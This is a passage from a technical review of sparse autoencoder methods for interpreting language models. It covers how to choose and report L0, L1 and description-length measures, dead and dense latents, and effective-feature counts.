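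Low similarity between decoder directions also doesn't show that the latents are features. Random directions in Gemma's residual stream are nearly perpendicular, so a frozen random decoder could have low similarity too. The statistic is useful for comparing autoencoders trained in the same way at different values of L0. It also doesn't measure the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the correct decoder direction and almost never be active when its feature is present, because TopK keeps other latents with larger activations.

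A single L0 may not suit every latent. In layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on probing at high L0, perhaps because its thresholds can differ between latents. In the toy model, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### Hedging and absorption

Mixing can also happen when the dictionary is too narrow and two related features have to share one latent, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. Suppose 40% of inputs are in French, a quarter of those are poetry, and the autoencoder has one latent for both properties. If each feature has strength 1, a latent that represents only "French" has an average error of 0.10, because it misses the poetry. Adding about 0.3 of the poetry direction lowers the error to 0.07, but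 the latent then includes some poetry even when the French text is not a poem.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this example. Poetry in French never occurs without French, so the extra component doesn't make the latent active more often.

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new one's. They measured this change, subtracted the change that random directions would give, and called the result the hedging degree. In Gemma-2-2B it was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536.

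L0 had much less effect on the hedging degree than width did, and only very low values made it noticeably worse in BatchTopK autoencoders. This effect is weaker than one would expect from the toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*. But the test detects only mixing that goes away when the dictionary gets wider, so it may miss mixing caused by a low L0.

Absorption happens when a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. Suppose one latent represents US cities and another represents New York. The token "New York" should activate both. But if the New York latent's direction also includes "US city", that latent can reconstruct the token by itself and the general one can stay off. If one in ten mentions of a US city is New York, the average number of active latents on those mentions falls from 1.1 to 1.0 with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The general latent now represents US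 cities except New York, so anyone who uses it to find mentions of US cities will miss those of New York.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption with a spelling task. It used probes to find the latents that detect a token's first letter, then used ablation to find other latents that carried the spelling information. Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. A low L0 also made a letter more likely to split across several latents.

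| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | reconstruction error | pressure for sparsity |
| Features involved | any correlated features | a general feature and a specific case of it |
| Latents for the two features | one | two |
| Worse when | the dictionary is narrow | the dictionary is wide or L0 is low |
| Effect on the general latent | its direction includes the other feature | it stays off in some cases |

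Changing the width therefore reduces either absorption or hedging but worsens the other. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same problem, because their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### What L0 predicts about usefulness

SAEBench is the broadest test of how L0 affects what one can do with an autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders from seven architectures, with values of L0 from 20 to 1,000. They found that different tasks favour different values:

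| L0 | What tends to be best there |
|---|---|
| Low | automated interpretability |
| Moderate | detecting a concept with one latent; removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| High | reconstruction; avoiding absorption; changing one fact about a city and leaving others alone; disabling one probe without affecting others |

Results on the last two tasks in the table were best at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when fewer latents are active, each has to combine several concepts, which fits the account of mixing above. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all the metrics.

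That recommendation is lower than the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. It is a compromise that gives weight to automated interpretability, which favours a low L0, whereas the latents appear least mixed in the higher range. The dictionaries also had different widths. The higher range is the better guide for someone who needs latents that each represent one feature.

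SAEBench also confirms that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other metrics. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven architectures on reconstruction. Yet it scored best on absorption, single-latent probing, removing unwanted cues, and both tasks that favour a very high L0.

L0 also affects whether an interpretability score predicts how well an autoencoder steers a model. Wang and colleagues, whose overall rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, also computed it separately at each of six values of L0:

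| L0 | Rank correlation | 95% interval | After selecting latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.01 |

The correlation seems to weaken as L0 rises, but the intervals are wide and overlap a lot. Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, from five architectures on each of three language models. Some of the correlation at an L0 of 50 could therefore come from differences between the language models, if one of them scores well on both tests.

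The last column repeats the analysis with latents chosen for steering. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its top token, and favoured those with the largest changes. Choosing latents this way more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.13 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of the gain may be selection bias, because they kept whichever group of latents steered best in each autoencoder. The overall correlation fell to 0.08, and no value in the column is distinguishable from zero.

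At a very low L0, an interpretability score is therefore at best a modest guide to steering. At an L0 of 160 and above, which includes the range where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the cleanest latents, there is no good evidence that the score helps.

### The case for a low L0

A low L0 still makes it easier to explain what an autoencoder represents at one token. A person has to read about 50 descriptions at an L0 of 50 and about 200 at an L0 of 200. The individual descriptions may also be better. Gao and colleagues tried to explain latents with simple token patterns, and the patterns generally fit best when few latents were active.

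Their other tests favoured a higher L0. As L0 rose, single latents became better at detecting 61 known properties, such as sentiment or language, and removing a latent affected fewer output tokens. Both results worsened at an L0 of 512 in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions. With that many active latents, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the activations, so training does little to favour a meaningful one.

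In the toy model, an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 gives a list of active latents less than half as long as the true list of features, but every latent on it is a mixture of features. It would be better to train at the right L0, sort the active latents by how much they contribute, and show a reader the top ten along with the share of the total they cover. The reader then knows how much is missing, whereas a low L0 mixes the missing features into the other latents, where the reader can't see them.

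### Choosing and reporting L0

The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Fix the layer, the training text and the width of the dictionary, since the right L0 can change with any of them.
2. Train autoencoders at several values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering 20 to 200, but the results for Gemma are a reason to go to 500 or higher.
3. Check for dead latents before comparing the results. In the weather model, autoencoders with a low L0 took much longer to get rid of them, and some never did. A low L0 can therefore look worse than it is because training stopped too early.
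4. Plot decoder pairwise cosine similarity against L0. Rule out the values where it is still falling steeply, and look most closely at those just above the bend.
5. Choose among the remaining values with the task in mind. Use sparse probing if labelled examples exist, and test steering directly if that is the goal.
6. If L0 changes during training, start high and lower it.

Step 5 is harder in fields without labelled concepts. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared settings by reconstruction quality, how often latents were active, how much the decoder directions duplicated each other, and the number of dead latents. None of these measures is enough alone, but an L0 value that does badly on several is easy to reject.

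Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 automatically by adjusting it during training to minimise the similarity. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models, so training at several L0 values is still more practical.

A paper should report both the target L0 and the L0 measured on held-out text, because the two can differ in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which switches to a fixed threshold after training. It should also give the width, the number of dead latents, how L0 varies between tokens, and whether a few latents that are active on most tokens account for much of the L0. Most importantly, it should list the other L0 values tried and whether the main result held at each. If a latent for deception appears at an L0 of 60 and disappears at 200, it may be a product of the sparsity setting rather than something the network represents.

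## L1, norm ratios and description length as replacements for counting

L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Training also can't minimise it directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives the optimizer no gradient to follow. Researchers have therefore tried replacing it with the sum of the activations' absolute values (L1), that sum divided by the largest activation, or the number of bits needed to transmit the activations.

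### Why L1 is a poor report of sparsity

The L1 norm works in training because it pushes every activation towards zero with the same force, however small the activation is. A penalty on squares pushes less as a value shrinks, so it rarely produces exact zeros.

When used to measure sparsity, the L1 norm can rank a dense vector as sparser than one with a single active entry. The twenty-entry vectors (30, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1) have L1 norms of 30 and 20, so the second looks sparser even though all its entries are active. Doubling the second vector raises its L1 norm to 40 and reverses the order without changing which entries are active.

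Because L1 depends on scale, training can lower the penalty by shrinking an autoencoder's activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match, without making the activations any sparser. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1, as earlier work did. Even with this constraint, L1 isn't comparable between two layers whose activations differ in size.

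The penalty also distorts the activations it measures, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature has strength a and the latent's decoder vector already points in the feature's direction.

1. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf.
2. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best activation is f = a − λ/2.
3. With λ = 1, a strength of 30 becomes 29.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0.

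If the twenty features of the second vector are at right angles to each other, shrinkage halves its L1 from 20 to 10 while its L0 stays at 20. A fall in L1 may therefore be due only to a higher λ.

One can measure shrinkage by finding the factor that would best rescale an autoencoder's reconstructions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports reconstructions at about 98% of the right size for a model that plays chess and about 80% for one that plays Othello. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested the cause more directly on a toy network by freezing the set of active latents for each input and refitting only their strengths. In an autoencoder trained with L1, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In a TopK autoencoder with about the same L0, refitting also lowered the error, but the average strength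 changed by only −0.05%, as one would expect without a penalty on size.

Scaling the shrunken activations back up doesn't fully fix the problem, because training with L1 can also teach the autoencoder worse directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead gave the encoder separate parts for deciding whether a latent is active and for estimating its strength, and penalised only the first. Their gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction.

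### A test on data of known sparsity

Dividing L1 by another norm removes the dependence on scale, but the result may not match the number of active features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tested this on artificial data. It compared four candidates for a measure that ignores scale, changes smoothly, and equals k when k features are fully active. The candidates were computed from sparse coding, which alternates between searching for a dictionary and searching for each input's coefficients.

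| Measure | Formula | Result on artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | L0 | too high |
| Final loss | squared error + λ × L1 | depends on scale, so not comparable |
| Average coefficient norm | L1 / largest coefficient | close up to about 20, then flat |
| Normalised loss | (squared error + λ × L1) / (λ × largest coefficient) | close up to about 20, then flat |

The normalised loss is the average coefficient norm plus the average squared reconstruction error divided by λ, so it equals the average coefficient norm when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a single input has coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5 and a squared error of 0.1. Its coefficient norm is 2.5 and its normalised loss is 3.5, because the error adds as much as another active feature with a coefficient of 1.

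L0 did poorly partly because of how the test defined the correct answer. The data had 1,024 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, and each active feature had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Deng and colleagues therefore took the correct answer to be half the number of active features, so even a perfect count would have been twice the correct answer. The ratio comes closer under this definition. With ten active features, the correct answer is 5, L1 averages 5 and the largest coefficient averages about 0.91, which gives a ratio of about 5.5. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 20 means about 40 active features.

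The comparison with control data is a fairer test of L0. The controls were Gaussian data, Gaussian data rescaled to be heavy-tailed, with a few very large vectors, and vectors of random +1s and −1s. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss were both clearly lower for the sparse data than for any of the controls. L0 did not separate the sparse data from the heavy-tailed control, and the final loss did not separate it from the ordinary Gaussian control. The two successful measures still worked when the noise changed and when the dictionary was four times too large, but in 64 dimensions they did not reliably distinguish data with 20 active features from data with no sparse structure.

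Their success also depends on active features having similar strengths. For a single vector, L1 divided by the largest entry is the Hill number of infinite order, which is the Hill number least sensitive to small entries. A vector with one entry of 30 and twenty entries of 1 scores 50/30, or about 1.7, although 21 entries are active. Real latents often have such outliers, which were absent from the artificial data.

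Deng and colleagues then measured real models. The token embeddings of GPT-2, several small models trained on children's stories, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, all had a much lower normalised loss than a standard Gaussian. In four sizes of BERT, the embedding layer was the sparsest, and sparsity fell with depth before recovering somewhat in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect many features and the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

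These results have two limitations. First, a standard Gaussian spreads its variance evenly over all directions, unlike real embeddings, and a Gaussian concentrated in five directions would also look sparse. Second, the layer comparison used one fixed λ for each BERT model because adjusting it for every layer took too much computing. The normalised loss is independent of scale only if λ grows with the activations, so differences in activation size between layers could account for part of the pattern. The average coefficient norm gave a similar curve, which supports the pattern, but λ also affects that measure by determining which coefficients stay nonzero.

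Later work has weakened the inference from sparsity to learned features. Heap and colleagues found that a random network can turn Gaussian noise into data that an autoencoder codes sparsely, so a network can beat a Gaussian control without being trained. Another problem is that Deng and colleagues' measures stopped rising at L0 values far below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is right for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, although Gemma's residual stream has nine times as many dimensions as Deng and colleagues' artificial data.

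### L0 depends on how one finds the active latents

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) shows that the encoder has a large effect on L0. It proves that a standard encoder, with its single matrix multiplication and simple nonlinearity, can't recover every sparse code, even when the activations contain enough information. Some latents are therefore on or off because of encoder errors.

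Three kinds of encoder were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with its own dictionary of 16,896 latents. One was a standard autoencoder, another had an extra hidden layer, and the third used sparse coding with 100 small adjustments per batch. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each and predicted where they would be active.

| Encoder | L0 | Error | Median interpretability (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
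| Standard | 35.7 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 16,896, or 18.6 after a cut-off | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding produced no exact zeros, so every latent counted as active on every input. Ignoring values below 0.00001 lowered its L0 to 18.6, making it the sparsest of the three. L1 is much less sensitive to these small values, since 16,896 of them add up to less than 0.17. The encoder with the extra hidden layer had the most interpretable latents. Its L0 was the lowest before the cut-off but not after.

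Matching L0 across methods doesn't make them equivalent either. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several methods on Pythia-160M with an L0 of about 32. Explained variance ranged from 0.84 for a ReLU autoencoder to 0.96 for Matching Pursuit. The order was reversed on one of two measures of how well dictionaries agree between training runs, where ReLU scored 0.82 and Matching Pursuit 0.51.

### Counting bits

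L0 also ignores the size of the dictionary, which is why an infinitely wide autoencoder could get by with an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose charging for that size by measuring the length of a message. A sender and a receiver share the decoder, and for each token the sender says which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes B bits, so

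description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For the extreme case of one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them, and their formula gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin than they report, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

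A wider dictionary can have a lower L0 and a longer message. Suppose these autoencoders reconstruct equally well, with 7 bits per strength:

| Latents in dictionary | L0 | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 40 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 760 |
| 65,536 | 35 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 805 |
| 65,536 | 33 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 759 |

The wider dictionary's L0 has to fall to 33 before its description is as short as the narrower one's. The formula somewhat overstates description length, because naming latents one at a time also transmits an order that the receiver doesn't need. Counting only the possible sets of latents lowers the first two totals to about 601 and 672, so the narrower dictionary still has the shorter description.

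Description lengths are comparable only between autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore fix an acceptable error, train autoencoders that meet it, round the activation strengths as coarsely as the error allows, and compute the entropy of the rounded values. On images of handwritten digits, narrow autoencoders with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits, much like copies of the training images. An autoencoder in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it rests on looking at samples of latents from one simple data set.

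Minimising description length also avoids some needless splitting of features. Suppose two independent features each occur on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can use two latents, or three with one reserved for inputs that have both features. The third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, because one latent replaces two on 1% of inputs. But if each latent is coded separately, the message grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If the features occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent shortens the message from 0.938 to 0.685 bits, so minimising description length keeps it.

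The L1 penalty has a similar interpretation. Bereska and colleagues treat L1 as the rate at which an autoencoder transmits information, and *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) treats it as the length of the code for each sample, with a separate penalty for every dictionary entry in use. But L1 is not literally a number of bits. If we double all activations, halve the decoder vectors and double the step used to round the activations, L1 doubles but the transmitted message stays the same.

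### Whether a shorter message is easier to understand

Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that a reader can understand each latent separately, and that the explanation of several latents is the sum of their individual explanations. They call this independent additivity. With a linear decoder, the latents' contributions to the reconstruction do add up, but later layers are not linear, so the latents' effects on behaviour need not.

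*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested whether the effects of latents add up. It removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and checked how well the sum of their individual effects predicted the change in behaviour. The sum left something unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often very little. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it missed about 2% of the variance, compared with 12% when the same 16 contributions were mixed by a random rotation. Adding up effects worked much less well for steering with several latents at once. On MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions, the predicted and true orders of the combinations had a rank correlation of 0.59, or 0.78 when the prediction included interactions between pairs. Assuming that effects add up is therefore reasonable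 for explaining what active latents contribute, but risky for combining interventions.

The proposal also assumes that bits are a fair measure of a reader's effort. A person doesn't find the label "French poetry" harder to read because it comes from a dictionary of 65,536 entries rather than 4,096, yet the formula adds four bits for it. Conversely, someone has to write and check all 65,536 descriptions, but the formula counts the dictionary only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible over enough text.

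*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original proposal, applied description length to DINOv3, a vision model. It grouped latents into blocks that switch on together, so that one block can represent a range of related values, such as the orientation of a curve. The description length included the code, the dictionary and the remaining error. Specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying single latents: picking 32 of 8,192 blocks of three takes about 298 bits, whereas picking 96 of 24,576 single latents takes about 902. The total description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block, and blocks also detected image classes better than single latents did. This is some evidence that shorter descriptions can match concepts better. However, the advantage in detecting classes grew with block size, so the shortest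 description did not necessarily give the best detector.

A shorter description can also be less interpretable. If two concepts almost always occur together, using one latent for both takes 19 bits in the dictionary of 4,096, while using separate latents takes 38. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove a version of this with L0 as the measure of length. Whenever the best autoencoder at a given L0 mixes concepts, one that separates them must have either more active latents or a higher error.

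They then used the result to audit interpretability metrics on public Gemma autoencoders. A metric that tracks mixing should tend to improve as L0 and error are allowed to rise. Among pairs of TopK autoencoders in which one was at least as good on both L0 and error, the automated interpretability score changed in the opposite direction 89% of the time, and sparse probing did so 35% of the time. The audit is weaker evidence than the proof, because the proof concerns the best possible autoencoder at each L0 and error, and trained ones may be far from the best. Still, the audit means that a high automated interpretability score isn't enough to establish that a shorter code has kept its concepts separate.

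## Firing rates and the effective number of features

L0 and description length are averages over tokens, and an average can hide large differences between latents. A latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and the firing rates of all the latents add up to L0. A dictionary of 4,096 latents with an L0 of 32 has an average firing rate of 0.78%. L0 would be 32 if every latent had that rate, and also if 20 latents were each active on half of all tokens while the other 4,076 averaged 0.54%.

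### The density histogram

Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing rates of all the latents in a dictionary as a density histogram, which counts the latents at each rate on a logarithmic scale. When they compared training methods, they looked at how many latents were in use and how rarely the least active ones fired, because rare features are the hardest to find.

Many of the firing-rate histograms in "Towards Monosemanticity" had two peaks, in one example at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. The paper reports, from informal inspection, that almost all latents in the more frequent group were interpretable and almost none in the rarer group were. It calls the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and suggests that it comes from the autoencoder's training, not from the transformer. In Neel Nanda's replication, published alongside the paper, more than half of the latents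 were in such a cluster, with rates below one token in 10,000. Nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, and a single input activated 95% of them. A very low firing rate is therefore poor evidence that a latent represents a rare concept.

### Dead latents

Whether a latent counts as dead (never active) depends on the number of tokens tested, because a rare one may not fire in a small sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this in their artificial data, where many "dead" latents at an L0 of 15 did fire, but too rarely to be detected in the window they used.

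A large share of dead latents might seem to show that the network has fewer features than the dictionary has latents. But with identical settings, autoencoders had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the difference to a constant offset in the activations:

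1. Before training, a latent's input is w·x, where w is its random encoder vector and x is the activation vector. If μ is the average activation, this equals w·μ + w·(x − μ), and the first term is the same for every token.
2. Suppose one coordinate of x is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 on every token, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10.
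3. The first latent is then active on every token and the second on none. A latent that is never active gets no gradient, so training can't adjust its encoder.

The ratio γ measures the offset as the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. In a test on 100,000 tokens, the predicted share of latents that the ReLU alone leaves dead is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost zero at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. TopK makes the share much larger, because the always-active latents take most of the K places. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, the predicted share is 94% at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15. AlphaFold3, with a γ of about 15, did start with 98% of its latents dead, though some revived during training.

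Across 454 model-layer pairs, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial share of dead latents under TopK. Subtracting the mean before training lowered this share to under 5% for AlphaFold3. On ESM3, another protein model, an autoencoder with centred inputs recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents.

The share of dead latents also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders with 9,216 latents on Gemini's text embeddings. At 64 active latents, 29% were dead. Adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss reduced this to 0.4%. *Aligned Training* (2026) lowered the share from about 20% to near zero in ReLU autoencoders on Pythia and Gemma by constraining how the weights could change. The language model stayed the same in both comparisons, so the share of dead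 latents mainly reflects the autoencoder rather than the language model.

### Dense latents as suspected faults

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are hard to describe from their activations, and many researchers have treated them as faults. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an L0 penalty does little to prevent them. The penalty is proportional to the average firing rate across latents, so a dense latent does not increase it if others fire less often to compensate.

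One way to reduce the number of dense latents is to add a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, this penalty removed most dense latents and left the rest of the firing-rate histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse at a given L0.

Whether this made the autoencoders more interpretable depends on how one averages the scores. Suppose the 20 dense latents in the earlier dictionary score 0 for interpretability and all the others score 0.8. The plain average is 0.80, because dense latents are 0.5% of the dictionary. But they make up 31% of the latents active on a typical token, so an average weighted by firing rate is 0.55. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both. Their weighted averages tended to favour the new penalty over the standard one, but their plain averages showed no clear pattern.

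Smith and colleagues found that latents with higher firing rates were less interpretable in all their autoencoders. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same problem in a protein model, where almost no latent in a high-frequency band had a clear interpretation. Still, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether to remove dense latents. Some may represent something nobody yet knows how to describe, and the penalty may just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret.

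### Antipodal pairs

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that dense latents reflect something in the language model. The study mainly used public JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

Most dense latents came in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors, and scored each latent by its highest product with any other latent. For example, similarities of −0.98 and −0.95 give a product of 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked for such duplicates and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern also appeared in TopK autoencoders and in GPT-2.

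A pair of dense latents makes sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. Latent activations can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one latent for each side of zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses a solvable model of one-dimensional data to show that the training objective alone can produce dense pairs. The network may represent a single line that the autoencoder splits into two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that judges who didn't know which method a pair came from could rarely name an opposition between its two sides.

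Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents depend on a particular part of the residual stream:

1. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. They set the activations to zero in that subspace and trained a new autoencoder on the rest.
3. As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of latents that were not dense.

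The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the control still had many. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the original autoencoders, the number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training would probably not have removed them.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on a specific subspace of the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses that subspace, because a constant offset or a direction of unusually high variance could give the same result. Some dense latents did point along the decoder's bias, which tends towards the average activation during training. Repeating the experiment on centred activations would help separate these explanations.

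The individual latents are also less reliable than the subspace. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that training the autoencoder from different random weights produced the same dense subspace but different latents within it. A label on one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary direction in a meaningful subspace.

### What dense latents represent

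Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | What the latents track | Test | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation beyond ±0.4 | sentences and paragraphs mostly before layer 10; whole text throughout |
| Context binding | the topic or entity currently under discussion | steering shifts the topic correctly in over 75% of changed cases | middle layers |
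| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on token scores | over 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in these directions | last layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share it | last layer |
| Meaningful words | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | AUC above 0.75 | early layers |
| Principal component | the direction of greatest variance | cosine similarity above 0.75 | usually one pair per layer |

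Some of these properties are relevant to almost every token. To predict a full stop, for example, a model needs to track how far into the sentence it is. A dense latent is a natural way to represent this, and a penalty on firing rates would remove that latent or break it up.

Context-binding latents are the most unusual, because what they represent seems to change from text to text. In one text, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent in such pairs and asked a language model which latent's passages the output resembled. For the 11 strongest pairs, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The researchers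 can't rule out that these latents represent a general property too abstract to name. But if what the latents represent does change between texts, no single description can fit such a latent, and its automated interpretability score would be low even though it has a specific effect.

One pair of nullspace latents helps control the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, the entropy fell, but it fell much less when they held the final normalization's scaling fixed. The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in the last layer of GPT-2 medium also works through normalization. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

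The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Dense latents in layers 0 to 4 share much of one subspace, those in layers 10 to 22 share much of another, and the subspace in the last few layers differs from both. In the last layer, 40% of the dense latents are nullspace latents and 20% are alphabet latents.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of their tests are also lenient, since a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks. They suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The paper's title is therefore too broad, but its results are a good reason not to delete dense latents automatically.

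A smaller study had similar success with a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest features in a 30-million-feature transcoder. Those features did not form antipodal pairs.

### From shares to an effective number

A histogram of firing rates ignores how strongly each latent is active. Bereska and colleagues include strength in a single number for the whole dictionary:

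1. Run the autoencoder on many inputs and add up each latent's activations.
2. Divide each latent's sum by the sum for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ.
3. Compute H, the Shannon entropy of the shares.
4. Take F = exp(H), the Hill number of order 1, as the effective number of features.
5. Divide F by N, the number of neurons in the layer. A ratio above 1 counts as superposition.

This entropy is over latents, unlike the token entropy that Heap and colleagues computed for each latent separately.

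Suppose a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder has four latents. Each latent is active with strength 1 on 10 of 100 tokens. The table shows what happens if the fourth latent becomes dense, and if an antipodal pair then replaces the dense latent.

| Total activation of each latent | Shares | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 each | 4 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
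| 10, 10, 10, 35, 35 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 | 4.16 | 2.08 |

The dense latent lowers F by more than a third, even though the other three are as active as before. Replacing it with two latents raises F again, although the network has not changed. The effect can be larger in a big dictionary. If all latents are equally strong when active, the 20 dense latents in the dictionary of 4,096 lower F from 4,096 to about 1,440.

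F is better read as a measure of how evenly the latents share the total activation than as the minimum number of neurons that could represent the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues describe it. They cite Shannon's source coding theorem, but it doesn't support their description because it concerns the average length of messages that each name one item. If the four latents in the second row represent independent features, the network still needs four neurons to represent them without interference, not 2.56.

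### How F behaves in experiments

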